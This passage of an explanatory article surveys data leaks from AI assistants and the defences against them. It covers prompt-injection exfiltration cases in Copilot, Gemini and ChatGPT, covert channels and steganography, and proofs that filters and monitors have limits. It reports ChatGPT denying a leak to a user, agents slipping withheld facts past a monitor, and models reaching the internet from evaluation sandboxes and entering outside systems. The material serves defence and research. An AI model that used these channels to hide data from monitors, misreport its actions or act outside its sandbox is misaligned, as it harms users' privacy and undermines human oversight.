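CamoLeak, which Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found in June 2025, was a similar leak in GitHub Copilot Chat. Programmers use GitHub to store and discuss code, much of it private. Copilot Chat answers questions about that code with the permissions of whoever is asking. Mayraz hid instructions in a comment, where Copilot could read them but people could not see them. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that he extracted the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. He also had Copilot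 search private code for access keys to Amazon's cloud service, and SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* confirms that keys leaked.

GitHub, too, allowed pictures only from its own servers. It fetched outside pictures through a service that checked that GitHub had approved each address, partly to prevent this kind of leak. Mayraz found a way to leak data through that service. By August 14, GitHub had switched off pictures in Copilot Chat entirely, so attackers no longer had a list of approved addresses to get around.

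GitHub had closed a simpler picture leak in Copilot Chat a year earlier by blocking pictures from untrusted sites. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists five products that had the same problem before then, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard. By the time EchoLeak became public, he had counted a dozen (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025). He attributes the leaks to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out.

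Product makers have mostly dealt with the last of these, one route at a time. Google was already filtering pictures in Gemini's answers and redirecting links through its own site when the security company Tenable found three more flaws in Gemini products. Google has fixed all three. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft Copilot's search for businesses that let an attacker take emails, meeting details, files and login codes after a user clicked one link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the link led to Microsoft's own site and that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, made the outgoing request. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Microsoft patched another Copilot leak that Varonis had found in August.

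Limiting the length of web addresses would not have been enough to protect the login codes. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so it carries only log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits, less than many ordinary web addresses. The code expires within minutes, but a picture request can send it in less than a second.

### Instructions in pictures and sound

Pictures can also carry an attacker's instructions into an AI system. Many systems shrink large pictures before giving them to a model, to save computing. Shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height leaves one pixel for every 16 in the original, and the way the software combines those 16 can change what the picture shows. A similar effect makes a finely striped shirt on television seem to shimmer with broad bands that aren't on the cloth.

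In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes making pictures that looked innocent at full size but showed readable instructions once a system shrank them. The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's website and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, an AI agent from another company. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, a version of Gemini that programmers run from a command line. Data from the user's Google Calendar then went to an outside email address.

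That result depended on a setting that let a connected service act without asking the user first, so it doesn't show that any Gemini user's calendar data could be leaked this way. But even a careful user could not have found the instructions by looking at the picture, because Gemini CLI showed no preview and Vertex AI Studio, another affected Google product, displayed the original image rather than the version the model received.

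Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least to show users the exact image the model will receive. Its stronger recommendation is to require user confirmation before text in a picture can start a sensitive action. Trail of Bits does not report a fix from Google in its post.

Models can also receive signals in sound that people don't notice. CyberInsider describes AudioHijack, laboratory work published in 2026, in which researchers in China and Singapore altered ordinary recordings in ways listeners could barely hear. The alterations caused audio-processing models to download files, send emails and search the web. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the picture research, also extends the idea to the steps that prepare sound for a model.

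Other planted instructions arrive as plain text through a channel that users do not think of as input. The security company SafeBreach found that Google's Gemini assistant could pick up instructions from notifications of WhatsApp, Slack and text messages, so anyone able to message a user could try to steer the assistant. SecurityWeek reports that SafeBreach told Google in August 2025 and that Google patched the flaw in November by improving the classifiers that look for such content. These classifiers have to recognise an instruction in any form, just as filters on outgoing data have to recognise the data in any form.

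### Leaks from ChatGPT's sandbox

ChatGPT can write and run short programs, for example to draw a chart from a user's spreadsheet. OpenAI runs these programs in a sandbox that blocks ordinary connections to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the sandbox could still look up the names of websites.

Computers find each other by number, so before a program can connect to a site, it looks up the site's name on a name server to get its number. If the nearest name server doesn't have the number, the query passes to other servers until it reaches one that the name's owner controls. The owner can therefore see which name was looked up, even if no connection follows. Check Point's researchers sent data out in the names and commands back in through the replies.

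Name lookups are small, but they have room for valuable secrets. A name can be up to 253 characters long. Capital letters don't count as different, so a character chosen from the 26 letters and 10 digits carries at most

log₂(36) ≈ 5.2 bits.

The 512-bit key that Millen worried about would fit in about 100 characters, or less than half of one name.

Check Point demonstrated the leak with a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. The researchers' server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment, and the user saw no warning. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before sending data to another company, but it did not ask here because the model treated the sandbox as a place that data could not leave.

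The assessment was probably more useful to an attacker than the document. It was also shorter and contained new wording, so a filter comparing outgoing data with the uploaded file would have had little to match.

The attacker first had to get instructions into the conversation, either by persuading the user to paste in a prompt or by building them into a customised ChatGPT. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished the fix on February 20, 2026.

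Check Point reported another leak from the same sandbox in September. Each account's programs run in a separate container, a sealed-off environment that cannot contact other accounts' containers. Programs often need extra software packages, which all the containers got from one internal service. That service let a container attach notes to a package, and every other container could read them. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's description of the notes as a "shared clipboard".

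In Lampson's terms this was a storage channel. In the demonstration, a victim who had connected a Gmail account sent ChatGPT an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, but also followed a command that another account had left in the notes. It fetched data from the victim's email and put the result in the notes for the other account to collect. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) notes that the attacker needed neither a stolen password nor a server to receive the data.

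Data theft is harder to detect when it doesn't use an outside server. In 2025 another company, Radware, had shown that instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send Gmail data to an outside server. A monitor on outgoing traffic might detect that transfer. In the September case, the data moved between two customers inside OpenAI's system, so the same monitor would have recorded only ChatGPT replying to a customer. OpenAI has since shut down the package service that Check Point Research identified.

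Almost every component in these product cases did what its designers had allowed. The assistants were allowed to read the files, and the chat windows were allowed to load pictures. The sandbox needed packages and could still look up domain names. Each rule covered only one of the several steps in the leak. Removing a function closes its route completely, as GitHub did with pictures, but an assistant that could neither read outside material nor send anything would be of little use in an office. Flow labels are an attempt to prevent leaks without removing these functions.

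### What encrypted replies give away

Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces, so that the user can start reading before the model has finished. Encryption hides the words in each piece but, in the form most websites use, not their length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + *C*,

where *C* is a constant. Suppose a reply begins "You should see a doctor" and the chatbot sends one word at a time. Leaving out spaces, someone watching the network would see lengths of 3, 6, 3, 1 and 6. The observer could be the internet provider, a government with access to its equipment or another customer on a café's Wi-Fi.

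Many sentences fit the same lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found almost 800,000 ways to complete a short sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. They trained a language model to choose likely sentences from the lengths alone. This was easier because chatbots repeat stock phrases, especially in their opening words.

The team tested this on 10,000 replies from GPT-4, then the leading model. It reconstructed the opening of 29% of them almost exactly and counted 55% as successes overall. The 55% figure overstates the leak because the test for success was lenient. For a reply about foods that help with "mental focus and productivity", a reconstruction that said "weight loss and inflammation" counted as a success. The success rate on traffic captured from real services ranged from 18% to 53%. When the team trained its model on general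 web text instead of chatbot replies, success fell to 5%.

Weiss and colleagues proposed adding random padding to each message, sending words in larger groups, or waiting until the whole reply was ready. Cloudflare, a network company that also offers AI models, adopted the padding.

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or showed in *Whisper Leak* that an observer could learn the topic of a question without reconstructing the reply. They tested 28 models from many companies. They asked each model 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each one 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the size and timing of the encrypted messages.

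A classifier scores 100% if it ranks every conversation on the topic above all conversations on other topics. The paper's detailed results show scores above 98% for 12 of the 28 models, although its text gives the number as 17. Size usually revealed more than timing. Amazon's Nova Lite leaked least, with a score of 71.2%.

A real eavesdropper would have to find rare conversations among many ordinary ones, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well one would do if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

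That projection rests on less data than it might seem. Let *r* be the share of target conversations the classifier catches, and let *f* be the share of unrelated ones it flags by mistake. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target, the share of flagged conversations that are really on the topic is

*r* / (*r* + 10,000*f*).

The published figures fit a test on about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among them is a rate of 4.27 per 10,000. If one conversation in 10,000 is a target, a classifier that catches half the targets would then be right in 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5%, of its alarms, which is the figure the researchers report for four models. A perfect result therefore seems to mean no false alarms in 2,343 attempts. But a classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 780 would also have no false alarms in one such test in 20. If it caught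 a fifth of the targets, only about 1.5% of its alarms would be right.

Microsoft (2025) also warns that the precision figures are projections limited by its data. They could be too high, but they could also be too low, because the classifiers improved with more training and an eavesdropper who watches one person for months can wait for repeated alarms. The experiment used one topic, so it gives little evidence of how well an observer could tell apart two medical conditions, for instance.

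OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each message. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but Microsoft no longer considers the risk practical. It can still be right because targets are so rare that even a small rise in mistakes makes false alarms far outnumber real matches. Some other companies declined to make changes, and several never replied.

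None of the fixes McDonald and Bar Or tested removed the leak. Sending fake messages among the real ones kept replies fast but doubled or tripled the traffic. Grouping five tokens at a time helped most models much more than it helped GPT-4o mini, and the researchers could not explain why. A chatbot that sent messages of a fixed size at a fixed rate would reveal far less, but users would wait longer and the company would pay to send padding, as in Lampson's example of making a four-minute job look like a ten-minute one.

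### Shared processors and isolated computers

Companies that run AI models save work by keeping the results of recent prompts in a temporary cache. A 2024 paper by Zheng and colleagues, cited by McDonald and Bar Or, showed that a customer sharing a cache with others could send test prompts and learn what somebody else had asked from which replies came back faster. Mullen's two programs on Multics used the same timing effect in the 1970s.

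Customers may also share the graphics processors on which most AI models run. In *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs* (2017), Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh had two programs on one processor signal to each other by competing for its caches and calculating units. The programs sent more than 4 million bits per second without errors. Sending a terabyte at that speed would take about 23 days, compared with 2,500 years at the Orange Book's highest threshold. A cloud company can prevent this by giving each customer a whole processor, but that leaves expensive chips partly idle.

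Some organisations go further and disconnect their most sensitive computers from every network. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have spent more than a decade finding physical signals that such a machine can still send. In *AirHopper* (2014), a computer's video signal produced radio waves that a nearby phone picked up. *BitWhisper* (2015) used heat to signal to an adjacent computer, *Fansmitter* (2016) used the noise of a cooling fan, and *LED-it-GO* (2017) used the light that flickers when a disk is busy. The table shows how long two secrets would take to leak at the highest rate in each study.

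| Signal | Distance | Highest rate | 512-bit key | One-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Up to 40 cm | 8 bits per hour | 2.7 days | 114 years |
| Fan noise | Up to 8 m | 900 bits per hour | 34 minutes | 1 year |
| Radio from video signal | 1–7 m | 480 bits per second | 1 second | 4.6 hours |
| Disk light | Line of sight | 4,000 bits per second | 0.1 seconds | 33 minutes |

The highest rates generally require good conditions and a suitable receiver, so they may not hold at the greatest distances. Even the disk light would need more than 60 years to send a terabyte, so these channels are a poor way to steal a large model's weights. They are more practical for stealing a password or an encryption key, which is far smaller.

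All four studies, like the one on graphics processors, assume that the attacker has already put malicious software on the machine that holds the secret. Getting it there is usually the hardest part of attacking an isolated computer, and the attacker also needs a receiver nearby. The eavesdropper in Whisper Leak needs neither, so that leak is a more realistic worry for ordinary users, even though it reveals only a topic. Some physical signals are also easy to stop by covering a light or keeping phones out of the room.

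### Has anyone stolen data this way?

Researchers found all the product leaks described here, and the public record contains no confirmed theft through any of them. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) reports no known active use of SearchLeak. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone maliciously used the name-lookup flaw in ChatGPT.

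How much trust these statements deserve depends on what traces the leak leaves. A company that runs an assistant can search its records for unusual image requests or domain name lookups, if it kept those records and knows what to look for. Someone who only listens to encrypted traffic leaves nothing for the chatbot's maker to find, so the lack of known cases is almost no evidence about whether anyone has used Whisper Leak.

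Isolated computers have a longer record of real attacks. In *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), the security company ESET examined 17 sets of malicious software built to reach such computers. All of them carried data on USB drives, which staff were already using to move files in and out.

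## Can a filter recognise data that has been re-encoded?

A better filter might have stopped some of the leaks from AI products, such as the reworded medical assessment that left ChatGPT's sandbox, but some limits apply to every filter.

A content filter takes a message and either allows or blocks it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a filter by a set of permitted messages, which the owner chooses. The filter passes any message in the set unchanged and replaces any other with a permitted one, such as "I am unable to answer". Its decision depends only on the message, because it has no access to any prior agreement between the sender and receiver, even though that agreement may determine what the message means.

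### The one-time pad

The one-time pad, a textbook cipher, is the clearest example of this limit. The sender and receiver share a key, a string of random bits as long as the secret, and use it only once. The sender adds the key to the secret bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The receiver adds the key to the result in the same way to recover the secret.

If the secret is 1011 and the key is 0110, the message is 1101. Someone who sees 1101 without the key can't rule out any secret. Each of the 16 possible secrets has exactly one key that would have produced this message, and all the keys are equally likely. If the secret had been 0000, for example, the key would have been 1101.

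Let *S* be the secret, *M* the message and *K* the key. In the notation used earlier for covert channels,

*I*(*S*;*M*) = 0, but *I*(*S*;*M*|*K*) = *H*(*S*).

Only someone with the key can learn anything from the message *M*, and they can recover all of its content. A filter that sees only *M* must therefore block a diagnosis exactly as often as a lunch order of the same length. More computing power or better training would not change this.

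The filter could still block everything that looks like random bits. Cachin (2000) remarks in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* that "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". A company can likewise forbid encrypted attachments. To get past such a rule, a message also has to look ordinary.

### How well can a message hide?

In Cachin's example, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, are planning an escape by letter. The warden reads every letter and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. The warden only has to decide whether a letter contains a hidden message, not decode it.

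Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an ordinary letter is *x*, and let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that a letter with a hidden message is *x*. Cachin measures the difference between them by their relative entropy,

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)].

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) is zero if the two kinds of letter have identical probabilities, and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if *D*(*P*‖*Q*) ≤ ε, and perfectly secure if *D*(*P*‖*Q*) = 0. The definition assumes that the warden knows everything about the scheme except the key.

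A message can be unreadable without being well hidden. In one of Cachin's examples, ordinary messages always contain an even number of 1s, and messages with a hidden bit contain an odd number. Nobody without the key can read the hidden bit, but the warden can spot every message that has one. The relative entropy is infinite, so the scheme is completely insecure by this definition.

The definition limits what any detector can achieve. Let α be the share of ordinary messages it wrongly flags and β the share of hidden messages it misses. Then

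α log₂ [α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α)/β] ≤ ε.

For a detector that never raises a false alarm, this simplifies to β ≥ 2^−ε. If ε = 0.1, the detector misses at least 93% of hidden messages. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages can catch only about 10% of the hidden ones. Cachin shows that processing the messages can't increase their relative entropy, so the limit holds however sophisticated the detector is.

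A detector does better if it can examine many messages together, unless the scheme is perfectly secure (ε = 0). The relative entropies of independent messages add up, so 100 messages at ε = 0.1 have a total of 10. The lowest possible miss rate without false alarms therefore falls from 93% for one message to 2^−10, about one in 1,000. A filter that judges each message separately loses this advantage.

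Perfect security is hard in practice because the sender has to know how likely every ordinary message is. Cachin calls the accuracy of the sender's probability model the crucial issue. Nobody can list the probability of every email an office might send, and a sender who gets the probabilities wrong leaves traces. Text from a language model is easier to imitate, because anyone with the language model's weights can calculate how likely it was to write a given passage.

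In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed a less demanding definition, which requires only that no feasible computation can tell the two kinds of message apart. They proved that schemes meeting this definition exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Some of their schemes still work when the warden edits the letters.

### Filtering by meaning

Confidential information can also leak when it is paraphrased in plain language. A filter then has to assess what the text means, and developers often use another language model for this. Glukhov and colleagues give two reasons why such a filter can't always be right.

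A company might want a filter to block any program that would send client data outside the firm. But a program could begin with a long calculation and send the data only if the calculation finishes. The filter might have to run the program to find out, with no limit on how long that would take. More generally, Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computing, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

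Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is always right. A filter can still refuse every program it can't show to be safe, but it will then refuse many harmless ones too.

Their other argument covers answers of limited length. They assume that a model can rewrite an answer using any reversible rule the user gives it. They also count a disguised answer as forbidden if the original was forbidden and the user can undo the disguise.

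For any permitted answer and any forbidden one, some reversible rule swaps them, so the permitted answer might be an encoding of the forbidden one. A filter that doesn't know which rules the user has must therefore block it. The same applies to every other permitted answer, so the filter must allow everything or block everything.

The proof is valid, but its assumptions are strong. A rule that replaces one diagnosis with "The meeting is on Tuesday" is useless to someone who doesn't already know the diagnosis. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a general rule that works without knowing the answer. They also say that the proof doesn't cover filters that read the request together with the answer, or that examine the model's internal activity.

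A stricter filter might allow only replies from an approved list. This prevents unexpected wording, but the choice of reply can still carry information. With 16 approved replies, each can carry up to 4 bits, like the tax program's bill. Glukhov and colleagues argue that any output filter allowing at least two different replies could, in principle, leak a secret one bit at a time.

### When harmless answers add up

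A reader can also combine answers that reveal little separately. For example, a reader could learn from one answer that a patient is in Ward 6, and from another that Ward 6 treats cancer. A filter that checks each answer alone can prevent this only by blocking one of them, although each may have a legitimate use. The reader does need to know how to combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model could supply every letter of a secret without helping someone who doesn't know the order.

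Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure a leak by what an observer can infer from all the answers together. If the observer gave the right conclusion a probability of *p* beforehand and *q* afterwards, the leak is

*q* log₂ (*q*/*p*).

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee has a certain illness, and a model's answers raise this to 90%. The leak is 0.9 × log₂(9), or about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leak is only 0.03 bits, because the employer still thinks the illness is unlikely.

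The researchers tested this on now-outdated models, using exam questions about hazardous subjects. They compared sets of innocent-looking questions with attempts to force out a single forbidden answer. The innocent-looking questions leaked about twice as much in three of the four comparisons, and the difference in the fourth could have been due to chance. They set off the filters less often in all four.

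An owner could set a limit of ε on the expected leak from each answer. The expected total leak from *k* answers is then at most *k*ε, plus an allowance for dependence between them. Differential privacy weakens similarly when one fact appears in several records.

The researchers describe a filter that meets such a limit by giving the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returning nothing useful, where

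*t* = ε / (largest expected leak from one answer),

up to a maximum of 1. If the largest expected leak is 2 bits and the owner allows 0.1 bits, users get a real answer 5% of the time. If the 0.1 bits must cover 20 independent questions, they get one only 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 attempts. Honest users lose answers at the same rate as everyone else.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that any filter meeting such a limit also restricts what honest users can learn, especially when they want similar information to the attacker. A patient's doctor and employer might ask the same question about a diagnosis. An access control can tell them apart by checking who is asking, but a filter that sees only the words can't. In their 2023 paper, they recommend combining filters with access controls.

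### Filters with less computing power

Developers usually make filters smaller than the models they protect, because a filter has to check every message without adding much cost or delay. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in size can be a weakness.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a certain amount of calculation. In the original kind, the solver must square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by another number. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so using more processors doesn't help. The puzzle's maker knows a shortcut and can prepare it quickly. If a filter has a tenth of a second for each message and the model has ten seconds, the model can solve a puzzle that takes one second, but the filter can't.

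The theorem states that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent requests vary enough, and that the filter has no access to the model's weights. If the user and the model also share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail.

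Another of their theorems covers the model's answers, and it too applies to filters more powerful than the model. But it requires a harm that neither the model nor the filter can feasibly calculate. A complicated business plan whose wording conceals discrimination against some clients might meet that condition, but a plainly stated salary fits it less well.

The researchers designed the model in the main proof to open these puzzles and obey what it finds inside, behaviour they call contrived. The theorem therefore shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but not that any particular commercial model has this weakness. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), overstates this result.

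*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, adds tests of two published filters on 1,097 requests written to get around safeguards. Llama Guard, with 8 billion weights, let through 34%, and ShieldGemma, with 2 billion, let through 79%. When the same filters then checked the models' answers, about 20–23% of the original requests got past both of Llama Guard's checks, and 66–71% got past both of ShieldGemma's.

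Llama Guard let through 66–88% of requests that the researchers had re-encoded using simple, well-known codes. These codes had no secret key, so a developer could fix this weakness with a more capable filter, but even that filter couldn't decode a one-time pad without the key. The tests used harmful requests, so they don't show how often a filter would miss confidential data.

### How far do the proofs apply?

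Some of these proofs depend on mathematical problems staying hard, and AI has recently made progress on several such problems. The original time-lock puzzles and RSA, a common form of encryption, would both fail if someone could quickly factor the large numbers they use. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Someone making a puzzle could therefore choose a larger number.

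Some newer puzzles rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers on lattice-based encryption that Anthropic released on November 30. One describes new attack methods for a future quantum computer, but they pose no immediate threat, and the other three support the encryption's security. The one-time pad argument doesn't depend on any problem being hard.

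A larger gap lies between what some model could do in the worst case and what a given model will do. To leak data in disguise, a model needs the ability to hide it, something that leads it to do so, and a recipient who can recover it. In *Despite Instructions* (September 2026), Dineen, Ren and colleagues found that some but not all of the frontier agents they tested could pass on a withheld fact in messages that a monitor had approved.

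A defender can also change messages instead of only allowing or blocking them. A model that paraphrases every outgoing email can keep the facts while discarding the original wording and layout, along with many signals they might carry. Paraphrasing destroyed the signal in some of the subliminal learning experiments.

A paraphrase has to preserve some of the content, and a signal may depend on that content. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark can survive certain edits, a filter limited to those edits can fail to remove a hidden instruction. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so more thorough rewriting should remove more signals, but it also does more damage to contracts, quotations and computer code, where the exact wording matters. A faithful paraphrase also reveals any diagnosis that the original states openly.

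### What filters can catch

Filters are most useful against careless leaks. An employee may paste the wrong table into a chatbot, or an agent may include a customer's home address because it seemed relevant. The filter can recognise the address without knowing about any secret agreement between sender and receiver. It will still make mistakes, but the sender isn't changing the message to exploit them.

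Known strings are easier still to recognise. A company can list its passwords and access keys and have the filter search for exact copies. A random key of 20 letters and digits has about 10³¹ possible values, so the filter can block every match and almost never block ordinary text by mistake. But the company has to stop outsiders from testing guesses against the list, because Debenedetti and colleagues recovered secret keys from a filter that blocked matches.

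Filters can also limit bulk copying by counting how much data leaves, without interpreting it. Re-encoding doesn't get around this limit, because a hidden message has to fit into the choices that ordinary text leaves open. In a perfectly secure scheme, the number of hidden bits can't exceed the entropy of the ordinary messages. A common estimate for English is about one bit per letter. At that rate, hiding a terabyte would take at least 8 trillion letters, or 8 billion emails of 1,000 letters each, though a 512-bit encryption key would fit in one email.

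## What can a sandbox guarantee?

A filter has to detect a secret in whatever form it leaves. A sandbox with no way out doesn't have to, because an agent inside it can't send the secret in any form. But most useful agents need some connection to the outside, so designers often settle for looser containment that tracks where data came from or limits how much can leave.

### Isolation

The strictest arrangement uses separate hardware, much as Lampson's rule of total isolation would require. Proctor and Neumann describe a system in which each level of secrecy has its own computers, which aren't connected to those of any other level. This guarantees that data can't leak between levels unless someone breaks the rules or plants software that signals through heat, light or radio.

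The drawback is that people have to do all the coordination between levels. A user who needs a figure from another machine retypes it, or an operator carries a disk across. Proctor and Neumann warn that these procedures can become so complicated that accidental leaks are frequent and deliberate ones are easy.

A one-way link saves some of this work. For example, an optical fibre can have a light source at the outer end and only a sensor at the inner end. A hospital could use such a link to send new medical guidelines to an agent that reads patients' letters, without giving the agent a way to reply. But the sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived, so it has to send everything several times or accept some losses. An acknowledgement would solve this but would also create a covert channel, a problem that Moskowitz and Kang's pump reduces.

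Even when a sandbox isolates an agent, somebody has to read what the agent writes. Isolation means that information can leave only through the people who read or carry the results, but they can copy or repeat whatever they see.

### Test environments left open by mistake

Covert channels matter only once the ordinary ones are closed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed and entered outside organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January.

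The connection was open, so the models hadn't needed to break out. The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all four tests. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. The company blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither side knew about the open connection until the July review.

Spot checks would probably have missed the problem. The first three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. Even the July review missed the fourth incident, because its automated search overlooked some runs that had internet access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A much simpler check would have been to try opening an outside website from each environment before the tests began.

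Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had depended mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured test environment. The company now asks partners to check that configuration before every evaluation, have the model look for ways out under close supervision, and run a monitor that can end a test. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model wrongly told that it has no access may mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

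In September, Anthropic put more of the blame on its models, which had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. But it still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI's case shows that even correct configuration may not be enough, because the sandbox software can have an unknown flaw.

The recommended configuration still allows one outside connection, to the model. Companies often rent a model that runs on its developer's machines, while the sandbox contains only the agent's tools and files. Anything the model reads from those files therefore leaves the sandbox. A hospital that can't accept this has to run the model on its own computers.

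### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Flow labels let an agent keep its connections but restrict which data may pass through each one. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines labels with a plan that the agent makes before it reads anything untrusted. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user writes, "Send Carla the minutes she asked for. Her address is in the meeting notes."

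1. A planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that reads the notes, finds the address, fetches the minutes and sends them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the notes to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. It stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
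5. Before each tool runs, a policy checks the tags. Outsiders could have edited the notes, so the policy may ask the user to approve the address.

The first three steps resemble a design that Willison proposed in 2023. They prevent an instruction planted in the notes from adding a step to the plan, but the instruction could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. CaMeL's tags and policies deal with that weakness.

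*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a branch. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Preventing the agent from sending data to the wrong person also depends on policies that somebody has to write.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that also tests whether agents follow planted instructions. CaMeL's designers, whom Willison quotes, say that prompt injection is "not fully solved". They mention the work of maintaining policies and the risk that users will tire of approval requests and agree to everything. *ToolFence* (2026) reports tests in which CaMeL was significantly slower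 than lightweight defences.

In this design, the planning model never sees the contents of the files, so a company could improve privacy by renting a powerful model only for planning and running a smaller quarantined model on its own computers.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that the tags don't cover side channels. A secret might affect how many times a plan repeats a harmless web request, whether it stops with an error, or how long it takes. An observer could learn something about the secret from any of these, even if no tagged data left the system. They suggest limiting loops that depend on secrets, combining repeated requests into one, handling errors uniformly and making sensitive steps always take the same time. These measures would make the agent slower or less flexible.

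They also recommended proving that CaMeL satisfies noninterference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has since provided a noninterference theorem for a formal language that can express CaMeL-style agents. Like the earlier proofs about operating systems, this theorem covers only what its model represents.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The coordinator correctly treated text from the database as untrusted, but included it in a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so a command planted in the database led it to send job applicants' details to an outside address.

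The researchers' fix sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, with the tags attached to the data. On their benchmark, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of attempts without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the fix. Despite the 0.2% result, the database example shows that a system of individually protected agents can still be open to attack. The fix lowered task completion, though only modestly for the strongest models.

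### FIDES: hide what would taint the conversation

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), doesn't require a complete plan at the start. It gives every piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether its source is trusted. If an agent puts an untrusted email straight into its conversation, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, a problem called label creep.

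FIDES checks each tool's result before the main model sees it. If part of the result has a stricter label than the conversation, FIDES stores that part and shows the model only a name for it. The model can use the name to pass the stored part to another tool without reading it.

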